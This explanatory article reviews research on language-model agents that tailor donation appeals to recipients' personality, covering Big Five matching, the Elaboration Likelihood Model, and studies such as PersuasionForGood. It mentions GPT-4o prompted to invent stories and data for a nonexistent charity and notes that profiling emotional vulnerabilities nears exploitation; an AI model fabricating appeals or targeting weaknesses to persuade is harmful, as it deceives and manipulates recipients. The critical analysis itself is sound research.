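# Language-model agents that tailor persuasive appeals to a recipient's personality, and the risk of manipulation

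## What it means to tailor an appeal to a personality

Tailoring an appeal means changing its wording or content to suit what the sender knows or guesses about the reader. Advertisers, campaigners and charities did this by hand long before software could write. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now produce a separate version for every reader in seconds. *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a survey by Noels, Rogiers and colleagues of research from January 2022 to October 2025, lists that ability among the main reasons such programs suit persuasion.

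An agent is a language model given a written instruction, called a prompt, to hold a conversation or write messages toward a goal such as obtaining a donation. The recipient is the person it addresses. Researchers disagree about whether tailoring an appeal to the recipient's personality makes it more persuasive than a generic message, meaning a good appeal sent to everyone in the same form. Another question is when tailoring becomes manipulation, meaning influence that bypasses the recipient's judgment because it is deceptive, is hidden or exploits a weakness.

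### One request in six styles

Suppose a wildlife charity asks a stranger for €5 to help animals that have lost their habitat to construction. Six made-up versions of the request show what an agent can vary.

| Style | The request |
|---|---|
| Emotional | A vixen came back to her den in March and found a building site. Her cubs had nowhere to sleep. Please give €5 to help us find them a home. |
| Rational | Last year we moved 1,200 animals off building sites, and nine in ten survived the winter. Each move costs €5. Please pay for one. |
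| Formal | We should be grateful if you would consider a contribution of €5 towards the relocation of animals from construction sites. |
| Casual | Hi! Builders keep pushing animals out of their homes. Could you chip in €5 to help us move them? |
| Literal | Building work is destroying the places where wild animals live. Please give €5 to help us protect what remains. |
| Figurative | The city is eating the forest one bite at a time. Your €5 is a bone in its throat. |

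The formal and casual versions carry roughly the same information, and so do the literal and figurative ones. The emotional and rational versions differ in content, because the emotional one tells a story about a vixen and the rational one gives a survival rate. If the emotional version raises more money, the cause could be the feeling or the story, and an experimenter would have to hold one of them constant to find out which. The styles can also be combined, so a formal message can be emotional and a casual one can be full of figures.

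Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026), in *The Bots of Persuasion*, gave instructions of this kind to OpenAI's GPT-4o. They told the model to play "Alex", a fundraiser for a Wildlife Protection Foundation, and to keep each reply under 50 words. A rational Alex was to use statistics and research, and an emotional Alex was to tell personal stories with raw grief or joy. They chose donations as their test because giving involves feeling, reasoning and personal values, requires trust, and produces an amount that is easy to measure. Fraud also requires trust and a transfer of money, and an agent would need no new skills to commit it, since the foundation in this experiment did not exist and the researchers told the model to fabricate realistic data and stories.

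### The Big Five and how a questionnaire scores them

Personality psychologists mostly describe people by the Big Five, traits that everyone has to some degree. Openness is curiosity and interest in new things. Conscientiousness is orderliness and self-discipline, extraversion is sociability and energy, and agreeableness is warmth and willingness to cooperate. Neuroticism is a tendency to worry and feel low.

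A typical questionnaire lists several short statements for each trait, and the person rates their agreement with each from 1 to 5. Some statements describe the opposite of the trait, so the scorer subtracts those answers from 6. The trait score is the average. For example, someone who answers 4 to "I am talkative", 5 to "I start conversations" and 2 to "I am reserved" has an extraversion score of (4 + 5 + 4)/3, or about 4.3.

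A trait score is a position on a scale. "Extraverts" and "introverts" appear only when a researcher cuts the scale in two, often at the middle of the sample. The cut loses information, since a person at 3.6 may land in the same group as a person at 4.9. Researchers also choose where to cut. Joyal-Desmarais, Rothman and Snyder (2025), in *Achieving persuasion or avoiding resistance?*, also averaged people's answers to score their motives for volunteering, but called a motive dominant if it scored above that person's own average across six motives, so a motive can be dominant in someone who scores low on all of them. A score also doesn't record how sure people are of their answers. Briñol, Burton and colleagues, in *Strengthening personalized matching by targeting persuasive messages to strong traits*, argue that this is worth knowing because matching a message to a trait can have a stronger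 effect when the recipient is certain of having that trait.

### The agent's personality, the recipient's personality and the fit

The phrase "personality and persuasion" covers research on quite different topics, and readers can easily mistake a finding about one for a finding about another.

An agent's projected personality is the character it seems to have because of its language. Genç and colleagues state that an agent cannot have a personality and can only project one. They built eight versions of their agent, Alex, by combining an optimistic or pessimistic attitude, an authoritative or submissive manner, and emotional or rational reasoning, and then randomly assigned 360 participants to the versions. Although the word "personality" appears throughout, the experiment tests styles of agent and involves no tailoring in the sense above, because no version adjusted to the person in the conversation.

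Even the personality an agent projects can differ from the one its prompt asks for. In *On the Effectiveness of Creating Conversational Agent Personalities Through Prompting*, Gu, Degachi and colleagues (2023) quote a sentence from an agent they had prompted to reason analytically. The agent says that it cares deeply about animals and has found a purpose in helping organizations like the charity, but it gives no figures or arguments. One way to find such cases before the donations come in is a perception check, which asks people what style they noticed.

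The questionnaire measures the recipient's personality. The closest measure in the wildlife experiment was a separate set of questions about each participant's general tendency to feel empathy, which Genç and colleagues used as a control variable. Some people give more whatever they read, so a recipient's traits can predict giving even if the message has no effect.

To study whether a message fits its recipient, a researcher needs information about both. In *Personalized Persuasion*, Hirsh, Kang and Bodenhausen (2012) wrote five advertisements for a single product, each aimed at one Big Five trait, and compared people's ratings of the advertisements with their trait scores. Gu and colleagues had information only about the message, because a fixed script of ten lines stood in for the recipient. They write of efforts to "tailor" an agent's personality, but they mean shaping the agent, not fitting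 a message to a recipient.

Researchers also define fit differently. It can mean similarity, as when a lively agent addresses a lively person, or a complement, perhaps a calm agent for an anxious person. It can also mean whatever that type of person turns out to respond to, whether or not the agent resembles them. Only this last definition guarantees a benefit, because it defines fit as what works.

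It also matters what information about the recipient is used to tailor the message. *Elaboration and Validation Processes* (Briñol and Petty, 2015) uses "matching" for any fit between a message and a person or group, including fit to gender, identity or values. The term even covers messages that the sender merely says are for women, without changing anything else. That breadth is reasonable for a general theory, but an experiment that tailored messages to political opinions provides little evidence about whether tailoring to extraversion would work.

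### Why fit might matter: the Elaboration Likelihood Model

The best-known explanation comes from the social psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo. By the 1970s their field had many experiments but few stable findings. An expert speaker, for example, increased persuasion in some studies, reduced it in others and sometimes made no difference. In *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, Petty and Cacioppo (1986) tried to explain these mixed results by how much the audience was thinking.

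Petty and Cacioppo use "elaboration" to mean thinking about the merits of a proposal, which includes comparing its arguments with what one already knows. How much people elaborate depends on their motivation (whether the subject affects them, or whether they enjoy thinking) and their ability (whether the message is clear, whether they know the subject, whether anything distracts them). People with both weigh the arguments, which is called the central route. People who lack either one rely more on cues, such as a likeable speaker, an expert's title or the number of arguments, which is called the peripheral route. For example, one citizen might judge a tax reform by recalculating a tax return under the new rules, while another goes by the reputation of the official who proposed it. The two routes are the ends of a continuum, and most persuasion falls between them.

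Briñol and Petty describe an early experiment that shows the pattern. Students read arguments for a new exam policy that would begin either the next year, when it would affect them, or in ten years, when it would not. Students who expected the policy the next year were persuaded more by strong arguments than by weak ones, and the source's expertise made no difference. For students who expected it in ten years, only the source's expertise affected how persuaded they were.

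Petty and Cacioppo define an argument as any information that bears on the merits of a thing as a particular person sees them. Feelings can be central to those merits, so rational appeals do not always take the central route, nor emotional appeals the peripheral one. Their example is a cigarette advertisement that shows riders in a mountain landscape and lists twenty reasons to buy. To a teenage smoker who cares about image, the landscape is relevant information about the product. To an older person who does not smoke, it is only pleasant scenery that might produce a passing liking for the brand. By the same reasoning, the vixen's empty den is evidence to a donor who gives out of sympathy, and close to irrelevant to a donor who wants to know what €5 buys.

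So the model gives a reason to expect that fit matters: the same sentence is an argument to one person and decoration to another. Briñol and Petty describe several ways in which a match can then act, depending on how hard the recipient is thinking:

- A recipient who is barely thinking may treat the match itself as a cue, and reason that anything connected with one's own values must be good.
- Someone who is already thinking hard may produce more favorable thoughts about a matched message than about an unmatched one.
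- Where the amount of thinking is still open, a match can prompt more of it. Strong arguments then persuade more and weak arguments persuade less.
- If the match becomes apparent only after the message, it can make people more confident in the thoughts they already had, whether those were favorable or not.

The last two explain how a match can backfire. A charity with a weak case may lose money if a matched appeal leads people to examine that case closely. Teeny, Siev and colleagues (2021), in *A Review and Conceptual Framework for Understanding Personalized Matching Effects in Persuasion*, likewise warn against simply concluding that matching is good.

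This model has two limitations. First, unless an experiment measured how much people were thinking or varied the strength of the arguments, a researcher can use the model to explain any result after the fact, whether matching helped, harmed or had no effect. Second, the model does not specify which appeal suits which Big Five trait. Other psychological differences are closer to the emotional/rational contrast, such as whether people are generally motivated to seek out emotional or intellectual material, which *Affective-cognitive matching in persuasion* discusses. An agent that sends stories to extraverts is using extraversion as a proxy for a difference of this kind, and only data can show whether the proxy is any good.

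Petty and Cacioppo expect attitudes that people reach by weighing arguments to last longer, resist counter-arguments better and predict behavior better than attitudes that rest on cues. Either route can lead to a donation at the end of a three-minute chat, so the record of the donation doesn't show whether the attitude behind it is likely to last.

### When a difference between people is worth acting on

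An interaction effect is a difference in how well an appeal works that depends on a trait of the recipient. Researchers commonly look for one by fitting an equation of this form:

giving = b0 + b1 × appeal + b2 × trait + b3 × (appeal × trait)

Let "appeal" be 1 for the emotional version and 0 for the rational one, and let "trait" be 1 for extraverts and 0 for introverts. Then b0 is the giving rate among introverts who receive the rational appeal, and b1 is the change when introverts receive the emotional appeal instead. The term b2 is the gap between extraverts and introverts when both receive the rational appeal. The interaction is b3: how much more the switch to emotion achieves among extraverts than among introverts. A large b2 with no b3 tells a fundraiser whom to ask and nothing about how to ask them. (Gu and colleagues also report interaction terms, but theirs multiply one style of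 the agent by another, such as attitude by authority, and no trait of a recipient enters the equation.)

The following giving rates are invented. Half the recipients are extraverts and half are introverts.

| | Extraverts | Introverts | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional appeal to all | 60% | 50% | 55% |
| Rational appeal to all | 54% | 54% | 54% |
| Each group gets its better appeal | 60% | 54% | 57% |

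In percentage points, b0 is 54, b1 is −4, b2 is 0 and b3 is 10. Although the interaction is large, perfect tailoring yields 57%, two points more than the 55% from the better generic appeal.

Suppose instead that only 48% of introverts give after the rational appeal, and the other figures stay the same. The emotional appeal is now better for both extraverts (60% against 54%) and introverts (50% against 48%). People still respond differently according to their trait, so there is still an interaction (b3 is 4). But the same message is best for both groups, so tailoring gains nothing. Tailoring helps only if the better appeal differs between the groups, which in the equation means that b1 and b1 + b3 have opposite signs.

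The choice of comparison can hide this. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues point out that most research on matching compares matched messages with mismatched ones, and that a mismatched message can put people off. In the first set of invented numbers, sending each group the wrong appeal yields 52%, so matching appears to add five points when it adds only two. In the second set, a charity that still sends emotional appeals to extraverts and rational ones to introverts gets 54%. That is better than the mismatched arrangement (52% again) but worse than sending everyone the emotional appeal (55%). In an experiment without a generic message, tailoring would look like a success. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) is among the donation experiments that include a generic message, alongside personalized and falsely personalized appeals.

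All of this assumes that the agent knows who is an extravert, but usually it has to guess. If its guesses are equally accurate for both groups, the giving rate under tailoring in the first example is 52% plus five percentage points times that accuracy. At 80% accuracy, the gain over the generic emotional appeal falls from two points to one. At 60% there is no gain, and an agent that guesses less accurately would raise more money by sending everyone the emotional appeal.

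## Experiments with appeals written by people

Before language-model agents could write appeals, psychologists and marketing researchers wrote their own and tested choices of style, such as a formal tone or a sad story, one at a time. Papers on AI agents now cite those experiments as reasons to expect that style will affect donations. Some of the results are narrower than the citations suggest, and one citation seems to point to the wrong paper.

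### Formal and informal requests

Sundar, Cao and Pfeiffer (2020), in *Ask Formally*, found that formal language persuaded people to donate more than colloquial language did, but only in close social contexts. In four later studies, the team again found an advantage for formality. They argue that formal language suits the serious subjects charities mostly write about, so readers take it as a sign that the writer is moved and has made an effort. The effect also varied with belief in a just world, the idea that people generally get what they deserve, but only among people who held that belief strongly.

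Dutch allows a finer test because it has a formal word for "you" (*u*) and an informal one (*jij*, or *je* when unstressed). In *You Can Help Us!*, Sadowski, de Hoop and Meijburg (2024) changed only the pronoun in a short appeal to help save the environment or plant trees, and asked people how willing they were to donate. *Pronouns of address and donations*, the summary Sadowski and de Hoop published with the data, describes the informal appeal as more effective among the 220 participants, particularly the altruistic ones. The regression supports the claim about altruism better than the claim about participants overall, because the interaction between pronoun and altruism was statistically significant (p = 0.02) and the coefficient for the pronoun alone was not (p = 0.07).

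This interaction between altruism and form of address may not be useful for tailoring. The researchers had predicted that altruistic people would respond to informal address and that less altruistic people would be indifferent. If that is right, a charity can use the informal pronoun with everyone.

A follow-up experiment raises doubt about whether readers felt addressed at all. The researchers asked people whether "you" in various Dutch sentences meant the reader or people in general. For "You can help by donating money now", 93% of answers were "people in general" when the sentence used the unstressed informal pronoun, and 83% when it used the formal one.

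One team rewrote the style of whole appeals in English and the other replaced a single word in Dutch, so their results don't directly contradict each other. An agent told to "be formal" will change its vocabulary, sentence length and greetings together, which is closer to the English experiments. Genç and colleagues cite the research on formality to explain why an authoritative agent might raise more money, since formal language can convey status. But formality is not the same as authority, because it can equally convey deference, as in "We should be grateful if you would consider a contribution".

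### Figurative language

The usual source on figurative language is *The impact of environmental messages on consumer responses to plant-based meat* (Ye and Mattila, 2022), an experiment that randomly assigned 100 American adults to one of two advertisements. The literal one gave livestock's share of greenhouse gas emissions and the number of pounds of emissions the country would cut if everyone replaced beef at one meal a week. The figurative one opened with the slogan "MEAT IS HEAT", described livestock as heating up the planet, and compared that cut to taking 12 million cars off the road.

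On seven-point scales, readers of the figurative version found the environmental impact easier to visualize (4.89 against 4.14), reacted more warmly to the advertisement (5.00 against 4.27) and thought plant-based meat would do more against climate change (5.20 against 4.46). Each gap is about 0.44 standard deviations, a moderate effect, though the sample of 100 people makes each estimate imprecise. Readers found the two versions about equally believable.

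It is less clear whether the figurative version changed what people wanted to buy or eat. Ye and Mattila report only indirect effects on attitude and intention. The figurative style was linked to easier visualization, which was linked to warmer reactions and more faith in the product, and these were linked to better attitudes and intentions. An indirect effect can be statistically significant even if the two groups end up with similar intentions overall, because another influence may offset it. The participants also answered all these questions in one sitting, so the order of the links is an assumption.

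The two advertisements also differ in content as well as style. The figurative one adds the argument that livestock does more damage than the entire transport sector, which could be made just as well in literal language. Participants also perceived only a modest difference in style. On a scale where 7 meant very literal, they rated the figurative advertisement 4.96 and the literal one 5.72, both on the literal side of the midpoint.

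Gu and colleagues mention that the subject was plant-based meat, but they refer to consumer "behaviour", which Ye and Mattila did not observe. Genç and colleagues go further and cite the experiment as evidence that emotional or figurative language is a powerful driver of donations, although the experiment involved no charity and no money. Ye and Mattila describe the earlier literature as mixed. For instance, figurative language made online reviews by non-experts less persuasive and human service staff less credible. A fundraising agent could be more like the service staff than the advertisement, since it also has to answer questions and be believed.

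### Rhetorical devices

Both papers on AI fundraisers also credit a team led by Hui Bai with showing that three rhetorical devices are especially persuasive. The devices are antanagoge (offsetting a drawback with a benefit, as in "It's costly, but it will save lives"), anaphora (starting successive clauses with the same words) and the rhetorical question.

The published version of Bai's study, *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025), doesn't contain that result. It compared political messages by laypeople with messages by the language models GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The human writers competed for a $100 bonus for the most persuasive message. On a scale from 0 to 100, their messages raised support for a smoking ban by 3.4 points and for an assault weapons ban by 2.4, relative to an irrelevant text, and the models' messages did about as well.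 The researchers counted linguistic features to compare human and machine writing, but they didn't test any rhetorical devices.

The finding probably comes from Braca and Dondio (2023), who used machine learning to study these devices in *Persuasive communication systems*. They showed 1,022 people statements about the benefits of higher education, each using one technique, such as a rhetorical question, flattery or an appeal to authority. Participants rated how much each statement influenced them and filled in a ten-item personality questionnaire and a longer one about dysfunctional beliefs, such as needing other people's approval. Braca and Dondio then trained models to predict a person's rating from their profile.

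The models' accuracy ranged from 53% to 70% and was highest for rhetorical devices and flattery. Responses to those techniques were easier to predict from a profile, but the techniques were not necessarily more persuasive. A device that fails to persuade half the audience could still be the most predictable if the profile shows which half. The study therefore gives modest support to the idea that a profile helps in tailoring appeals. The models improved when Braca and Dondio added the questionnaire on dysfunctional beliefs, which measures emotional vulnerabilities. This bears on manipulation because a system that uses such answers to choose its wording is close to exploiting a weakness.

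Evidence on whether the devices work in general is mixed. *Computational Approaches to the Detection of Lesser-Known Rhetorical Figures* (2024), a survey, describes a pattern for rhetorical questions that depends on the reader and the argument:

| | Strong arguments | Weak arguments |
|---|---|---|
| The subject matters little to the reader | More persuasive with rhetorical questions | Less persuasive |
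| The subject matters a lot to the reader | Less persuasive | More persuasive |

One explanation, from the Elaboration Likelihood Model, is that a rhetorical question can start an indifferent reader thinking but interrupts a reader who is already thinking. These opposite effects could easily average out to nearly zero over many texts. Consistent with this, *Persuasion Index* (2026), which scores texts on 15 rhetorical dimensions, reports that rhetorical questions, direct address and frequent personal pronouns did not reliably distinguish the more persuasive arguments in its collections.

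### One child or three million

The research on stories and statistics comes closest to the emotional and rational appeals that agents now produce, and it measures how much money people donate. *Sympathy and Callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007) reports experiments in which people received $5 for an unrelated survey and then read a request from a charity. Some read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali who faced severe hunger. Others read figures about food shortages affecting millions of people in Africa. They could donate any of their $5 by putting it in an envelope.

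In one of the experiments, people gave an average of $2.38 after reading about Rokia and $1.14 after reading the statistics. A third group read both and gave $1.43, so adding true and relevant information to Rokia's story reduced donations by almost a dollar per person. In another experiment, participants who first did calculations gave Rokia $1.26, compared with $2.34 from those who first answered questions about their feelings. The researchers concluded that deliberate thought reduces sympathy for an identified victim without increasing it for statistical ones. Researchers call the extra generosity toward one known person the identifiable-victim effect.

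Later studies found a much smaller effect from identifying a victim. In a 2016 meta-analysis of 41 results, Lee and Feeley found an average correlation of 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping, which corresponds to about a tenth of a standard deviation. They found the effect mainly when the victim was a single child in poverty, shown in a photograph. Maier, Wong and Feldman repeated the original design in 2023 with 1,004 online participants and found no advantage for the identified child.

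Field evidence is more favorable. Sudhir, Roy and Cherian varied the text of mailings to about 185,000 potential donors in India, and describing an identified victim increased both the number of donors and the amount they gave. *Carefully chosen wording can increase donations by over 300 percent* (2016), a press release about that research, puts the largest gain in its title. Few strangers respond to a charity's letter, so a large percentage increase can mean few additional donors. If one recipient in a thousand would have given anyway, a 300% increase means three more donors per thousand letters.

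These results justify trying a story about one person in a fundraising letter, but not assuming that it will outperform other appeals. They also don't show which features of the letter produced the effect. Rokia's letter had a name, a face, a single beneficiary and an emotional tone, and the statistical letter had none of these. An agent that tells a moving story without a photograph may reproduce only part of the effect.

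Outside charity appeals, the advantage can reverse. Ta and colleagues, in *An inclusive real world investigation of persuasion in language and verbal behavior*, studied a website where people debate and publicly mark the messages that changed their views. The successful messages were longer, more analytic and less anecdotal. The study was observational, so the writers of long, analytic messages may have known more about their subjects. The readers had also come to the site looking for arguments, while few people who receive a charity's appeal are looking for them.

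### Advertisements matched to the Big Five

None of these experiments fitted a message to a Big Five trait. Hirsh, Kang and Bodenhausen made the best-known early attempt to do so, with five advertisements for a mobile phone. The version for extraverts promised excitement, and the version for people high in neuroticism promised safety. The 324 survey respondents rated an advertisement more highly the better it fitted their own traits.

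The participants rated advertisements for an imaginary phone and bought nothing, and there was no generic advertisement for comparison.

*Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski, Nave and Stillwell, 2017) reports three Facebook campaigns that tested appeals tailored to personality. The campaigns reached more than 3.5 million people. Facebook did not let advertisers select users by personality, so the researchers used "likes" as a proxy. They knew from earlier data which pages extraverts and introverts tended to like, and they sent advertisements to people with those interests. They did not measure the personality of anyone who saw an advertisement.

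The first campaign advertised a beauty retailer to two audiences, one probably more extraverted and the other probably more introverted. Each audience received both a lively advertisement and a quiet one with slogans such as "Beauty doesn't have to shout". People who saw the advertisement that matched their audience's likely personality had about 1.5 times the odds of buying as people who saw the other one. But only 390 of the roughly 3.1 million people bought anything. If the matched and mismatched advertisements reached equal numbers, the difference is about 80 purchases.

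The second campaign matched advertisements for a crossword app to openness, and again the matched versions drew more clicks and installations. The third tested two advertisements for a puzzle game on a probably introverted audience. The standard text advertised intense action, while the matched text presented the game as a way to relax after a hard day, and the matched text performed better. Advertisers most need this comparison between matched and standard text, but the researchers showed both texts only to the introverted audience. Extraverts might also have preferred the relaxing text, so it may simply have been a better advertisement regardless of personality.

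Eckles, Gordon and Johnson objected in a 2018 letter that the campaigns were not properly randomized. An advertiser on Facebook chooses an audience, but Facebook's software selects which members see each advertisement and favors those it predicts will respond. The extraverts who saw the lively advertisement may therefore have differed from those who saw the quiet one, for example in age or how often they shop online. A difference in purchases could then be due entirely to who saw each advertisement rather than to its wording.

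Matz and her co-authors replied that Facebook's optimization was highly unlikely to explain their results. The beauty campaign gives them some support, because each advertisement did better with the audience it was written for. If the software had merely found better customers for one advertisement, that advertisement should have done better with both audiences. But the software could also produce this pattern if, for example, the lively advertisement appealed to young women and the extraverted audience contained more of them. The software would then find more good prospects for the lively advertisement in that audience, and age would explain the effect that the researchers attribute to personality.

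So the objection to the design stands, even if its proposed explanation may be wrong. The campaigns are reasonable evidence that an advertiser who uses such a strategy on Facebook can sell more, but weaker evidence that people respond to a message because it fits their personality.

A much broader body of experiments supports matching in general. In *Appealing to Motivation to Change Attitudes, Intentions, and Behavior*, a 2022 meta-analysis of 702 experimental tests, Joyal-Desmarais and five colleagues found that matched messages were more persuasive on average. The analysis covers matching to many kinds of motives, values and goals, so it does not give an estimate for the Big Five alone. Because most of this research compares matched messages with mismatched ones, the average probably overstates the gain over a good generic letter.

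### Ratings, clicks and money

The experiments described so far measured different outcomes, and a gain on one does not guarantee a gain on another. A rating commits the participant to nothing and everyone provides one, so a few hundred people are enough to detect a modest difference. A click takes a second and may reflect only curiosity. Purchases and donations cost money, and very few people make them. In the beauty campaign, about one person in 300 clicked and one in 8,000 bought.

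Suppose a charity shows each of two appeals to 100,000 people (the numbers are invented).

| | Clicks | Donors | Average gift | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal A | 1,400 | 50 | €10 | €500 |
| Appeal B | 1,000 | 60 | €10 | €600 |

Appeal A gets 40% more clicks than Appeal B but raises less money, perhaps because its opening line makes people curious about something other than the cause. The amount raised depends on both the share of people who give and the size of their gifts. If Appeal B had attracted its extra donors by asking for "whatever you can spare", its average gift might have dropped to €8 and its total to €480.

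Another problem with ratings is that, as Bai and colleagues point out, people can come to think better of a message without changing their minds about its subject. The decision whether to donate can also affect the rating. Someone who has just refused to give may find fault with the request, because a rude request is easier to refuse without feeling selfish. A correlation between liking an appeal and donating is therefore poor evidence that making the appeal more likeable would raise more money.

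### From one choice to a conversation

An agent makes all these choices at once. Six two-way choices, such as formal or casual and story or statistics, give 64 versions of a message. Combining the winning option from each experiment can fail because the effect of one choice can depend on the others, as the $1.43 for Rokia with statistics shows. Genç and colleagues also cite charity experiments in which negative framing worked better with statistics and positive framing worked better with anecdotes. They argue that features of language are too intertwined to change one without changing others, and that researchers should test combinations.

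None of the experiments above let recipients reply. A reader of Rokia's letter, for example, could not ask how much of the money would reach her. An agent in a conversation has to answer such questions, and a good answer may matter more than the style of its opening line. The recipient's replies may also give the agent information that no questionnaire covered.

Replies also make it harder to tell which appeals work. If a fundraiser tells a sad story only after someone hesitates, sad stories will tend to precede refusals, even if every one of them helped. A story can also seem more effective than it is if the fundraiser saves it for people who already seem sympathetic. Researchers would have to assign the appeal at random, either for the whole conversation or at a fixed point within it, to separate its effect from the reason for choosing it. This is difficult with human fundraisers because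 they tend to adapt to the person they are talking to.

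## Recorded donation conversations between people

In *Persuasion for Good*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2019) recorded 1,017 online conversations in which one person tried to persuade another to donate to the charity Save the Children. The participants had filled in a personality questionnaire beforehand, so researchers can test whether, for example, extraverts gave more often when the persuader appealed to their feelings. Other researchers have since reanalyzed the collection, known as PersuasionForGood, and trained AI agents on it.

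Both sides of every conversation were people. The only AI in Wang and colleagues' study was a classifier trained to recognize persuasion strategies in the transcripts. Gu and colleagues describe the persuader as an agent, which is an easy mistake because the study's subtitle is *Towards a Personalized Persuasive Dialogue System*, but Wang and colleagues had not yet built that system. Their rules for the agents they hoped to build were that recipients should know they are talking to a program and should consent to any analysis of their psychological traits.

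### How the conversations worked

The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each answered 62 questions about their Big Five traits, moral views, values and way of making decisions. The researchers then paired them and randomly chose one person in each pair to be the persuader. Persuaders received tips on persuasion strategies with example sentences, while recipients knew only that they would talk about a charity. After at least ten turns, each person privately typed how much of their task payment to donate. Of the 1,017 recipients, 545 (54%) gave something, as did 42% of the persuaders.

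In one conversation that Wang and colleagues print in full, the persuader describes the charity's work, mentions children killed in Syria and offers to donate too. The recipient agrees to give the full payment of 30 cents, but also mentions running a small aid organization in the Philippines with their husband. Someone who already does aid work might have agreed to almost any appeal for a donation.

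The private entry matters because people did not always donate what they promised. *Persuasion for Good* reports that 236 recipients agreed to donate in the conversations the team studied most closely, but 88 of them gave nothing and 22 gave less than they had promised. (The paper gives these as 43% and 11%, which would fit a total nearer 200.) Counting each "yes" in the chat as a donation would have greatly overstated the persuaders' success.

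The donation amounts are much less reliable than the record of who gave. Wang and colleagues report an average donation of $0.35. Petrova, Sokol and State (2026), in *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?*, report $2.17 for the same 1,017 conversations. Goodall, Luppi and Mediano (2026), in *Information Dynamics of Language Communication*, report a median of $0.25 but a mean of $39.74 for a subset of 300. That mean implies a total of about $11,900 for the subset, while Petrova and colleagues' average implies about $2,200 for the whole collection. Nobody could give more than the task payment, so the larger averages cannot reflect real donations. The averages probably differ because each team handled a few extreme text-box entries differently. These entries may have come from people who typed "30" to mean 30 cents. The results below therefore cover only whether people gave.

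### Ten strategies

Four research assistants labeled the persuaders' sentences in 300 of the conversations. They used ten strategy labels, plus others for greetings, thanks and the request itself. The table shows how often each strategy occurred and its coefficient in a regression that predicts whether the recipient gave. A positive coefficient means the strategy was associated with a higher chance of giving, and the asterisk marks the only statistically significant coefficient (p < 0.05).

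| Strategy | What the persuader does | Sentences | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical appeal | Argues from reasons and evidence | 325 | 0.06 |
| Emotional appeal | Tells stories or arouses empathy, anger or guilt | 237 | 0.03 |
| Credibility appeal | Cites the charity's credentials and record | 779 | −0.11 |
| Foot-in-the-door | Asks for a little first, then for more | 134 | 0.06 |
| Self-modeling | Offers to donate too | 150 | −0.02 |
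| Personal story | Recounts someone's experience of giving or of being helped | 91 | 0.36 |
| Donation information | Explains how the donation works | 362 | 0.31* |
| Source question | Asks whether the recipient knows the charity | 167 | 0.11 |
| Task question | Asks what the recipient thinks of the charity | 180 | −0.004 |
| Personal question | Asks about the recipient's life, such as whether they have children | 151 | 0.02 |

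Emotional and logical appeals both have coefficients close to zero, so neither shows an advantage across recipients as a whole. The labels overlap somewhat. The classifier sometimes mistook personal stories for emotional appeals, and confused emotional appeals with logical ones because people put feeling into their arguments.

Donation information is the exception, but it may result from the decision to give. Wang and colleagues point out that people who already intend to donate are more likely to ask how. In the conversation with the aid worker, for instance, the recipient asks whether the money comes out of their pay, and the persuader's answer counts as donation information. Goodall and colleagues also found that this strategy was associated with giving (p = 0.013), but they analyzed the same 300 conversations, so their result is not independent confirmation.

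Goodall and colleagues also found that the persuader's earlier messages helped a language model a great deal in predicting what the recipient would write next, while the recipient's messages hardly helped it predict what the persuader would write. But recipients whose replies followed the persuader's lead more closely were no more likely to give (p = 0.84). The paper reports 220 donors in the 300 conversations, but if 88 people broke their promise, at most 212 can have given, so some of the 220 may only have promised to give.

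### Who gave

The recipient's character predicted giving better than the persuader's strategy did. Across all 1,017 conversations, each extra point of agreeableness multiplied the odds of giving by about 1.8 (p < 0.001). People who cared more about protecting others from harm also gave more often, as did older people and those who described themselves as rational decision-makers. Extraversion and neuroticism made no clear difference. Goodall and colleagues found a weaker, non-significant link with agreeableness, but they had fewer conversations, and their model also included care and benevolence, which overlap with agreeableness.

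The result for agreeableness fits with *The influence of personality traits on the effect of persuasion strategies*, a review of 80 articles, which concludes that agreeable people respond most to persuasion strategies in general. For a fundraiser, though, this is mainly a reason to approach agreeable people.

### Do emotional appeals work better on extraverts?

Wang and colleagues looked for interactions between personality traits and persuasion strategies among 252 recipients, after removing repeat entries. Emotional appeals were associated with more giving among more extraverted recipients, as were personal questions among more neurotic ones. The team suggested that an agent could use emotional appeals more often with extraverts.

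The interaction between extraversion and emotional appeals has a coefficient of 0.54, so each extra point of extraversion multiplies the effect of an emotional appeal on the odds of giving by about 1.7. Emotional appeals made almost no difference on average. If the interaction is real, they would therefore make extraverts more likely to give and introverts less likely, which would make tailoring worthwhile.

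The main reason for doubt is the number of tests. Ten strategies and five traits give 50 possible interactions, and the paper's appendix reports all of them. If none were real, about 2.5 would still be expected to pass p < 0.05 by chance. In fact six did:

| Recipients who score higher on | Strategy | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | Emotional appeal | 0.54 |
| Neuroticism | Personal question | 0.76 |
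| Neuroticism | Logical appeal | 0.43 |
| Agreeableness | Source question | −1.34 |
| Agreeableness | Task question | −0.82 |
| Conscientiousness | Credibility appeal | −0.58 |

Six is somewhat more than the 2.5 expected by chance. If there were no real interactions and the 50 tests were independent, six or more would pass about 4% of the time. The tests aren't independent, because they involve the same people and overlapping traits, so the 4% figure is only a rough guide. Some of the six may well be real, but there is no good way to tell which from the data.

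Researchers usually deal with this problem by requiring stronger evidence from each test. The strictest common method, the Bonferroni correction, divides 0.05 by the number of tests, so an interaction here would need p < 0.001. The more lenient Benjamini-Hochberg method accepts a small share of false positives, but with six results below 0.05, at least one would still have to be 0.006 or lower. None of the six was below 0.01, so they all fail both corrections.

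The appendix also lists 80 interactions between the strategies and people's moral views or decision styles. Five had p < 0.05, and chance alone would produce about four. The paper reports no interactions with the ten values in the questionnaire, although the team had expected benevolence, one of the ten, to matter.

The extraversion result could be explained by the fact that extraverts are sociable and a moving story is a social way to ask. The largest of the six coefficients is harder to explain. It suggests that asking agreeable people whether they have heard of Save the Children makes them much less likely to give, and Wang and colleagues do not discuss it. Their conclusion recommends the same question for people high in openness, but that interaction is not significant, even though its coefficient is 1.40. The sample is too small for this kind of analysis, since it can't distinguish a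 coefficient that large from zero.

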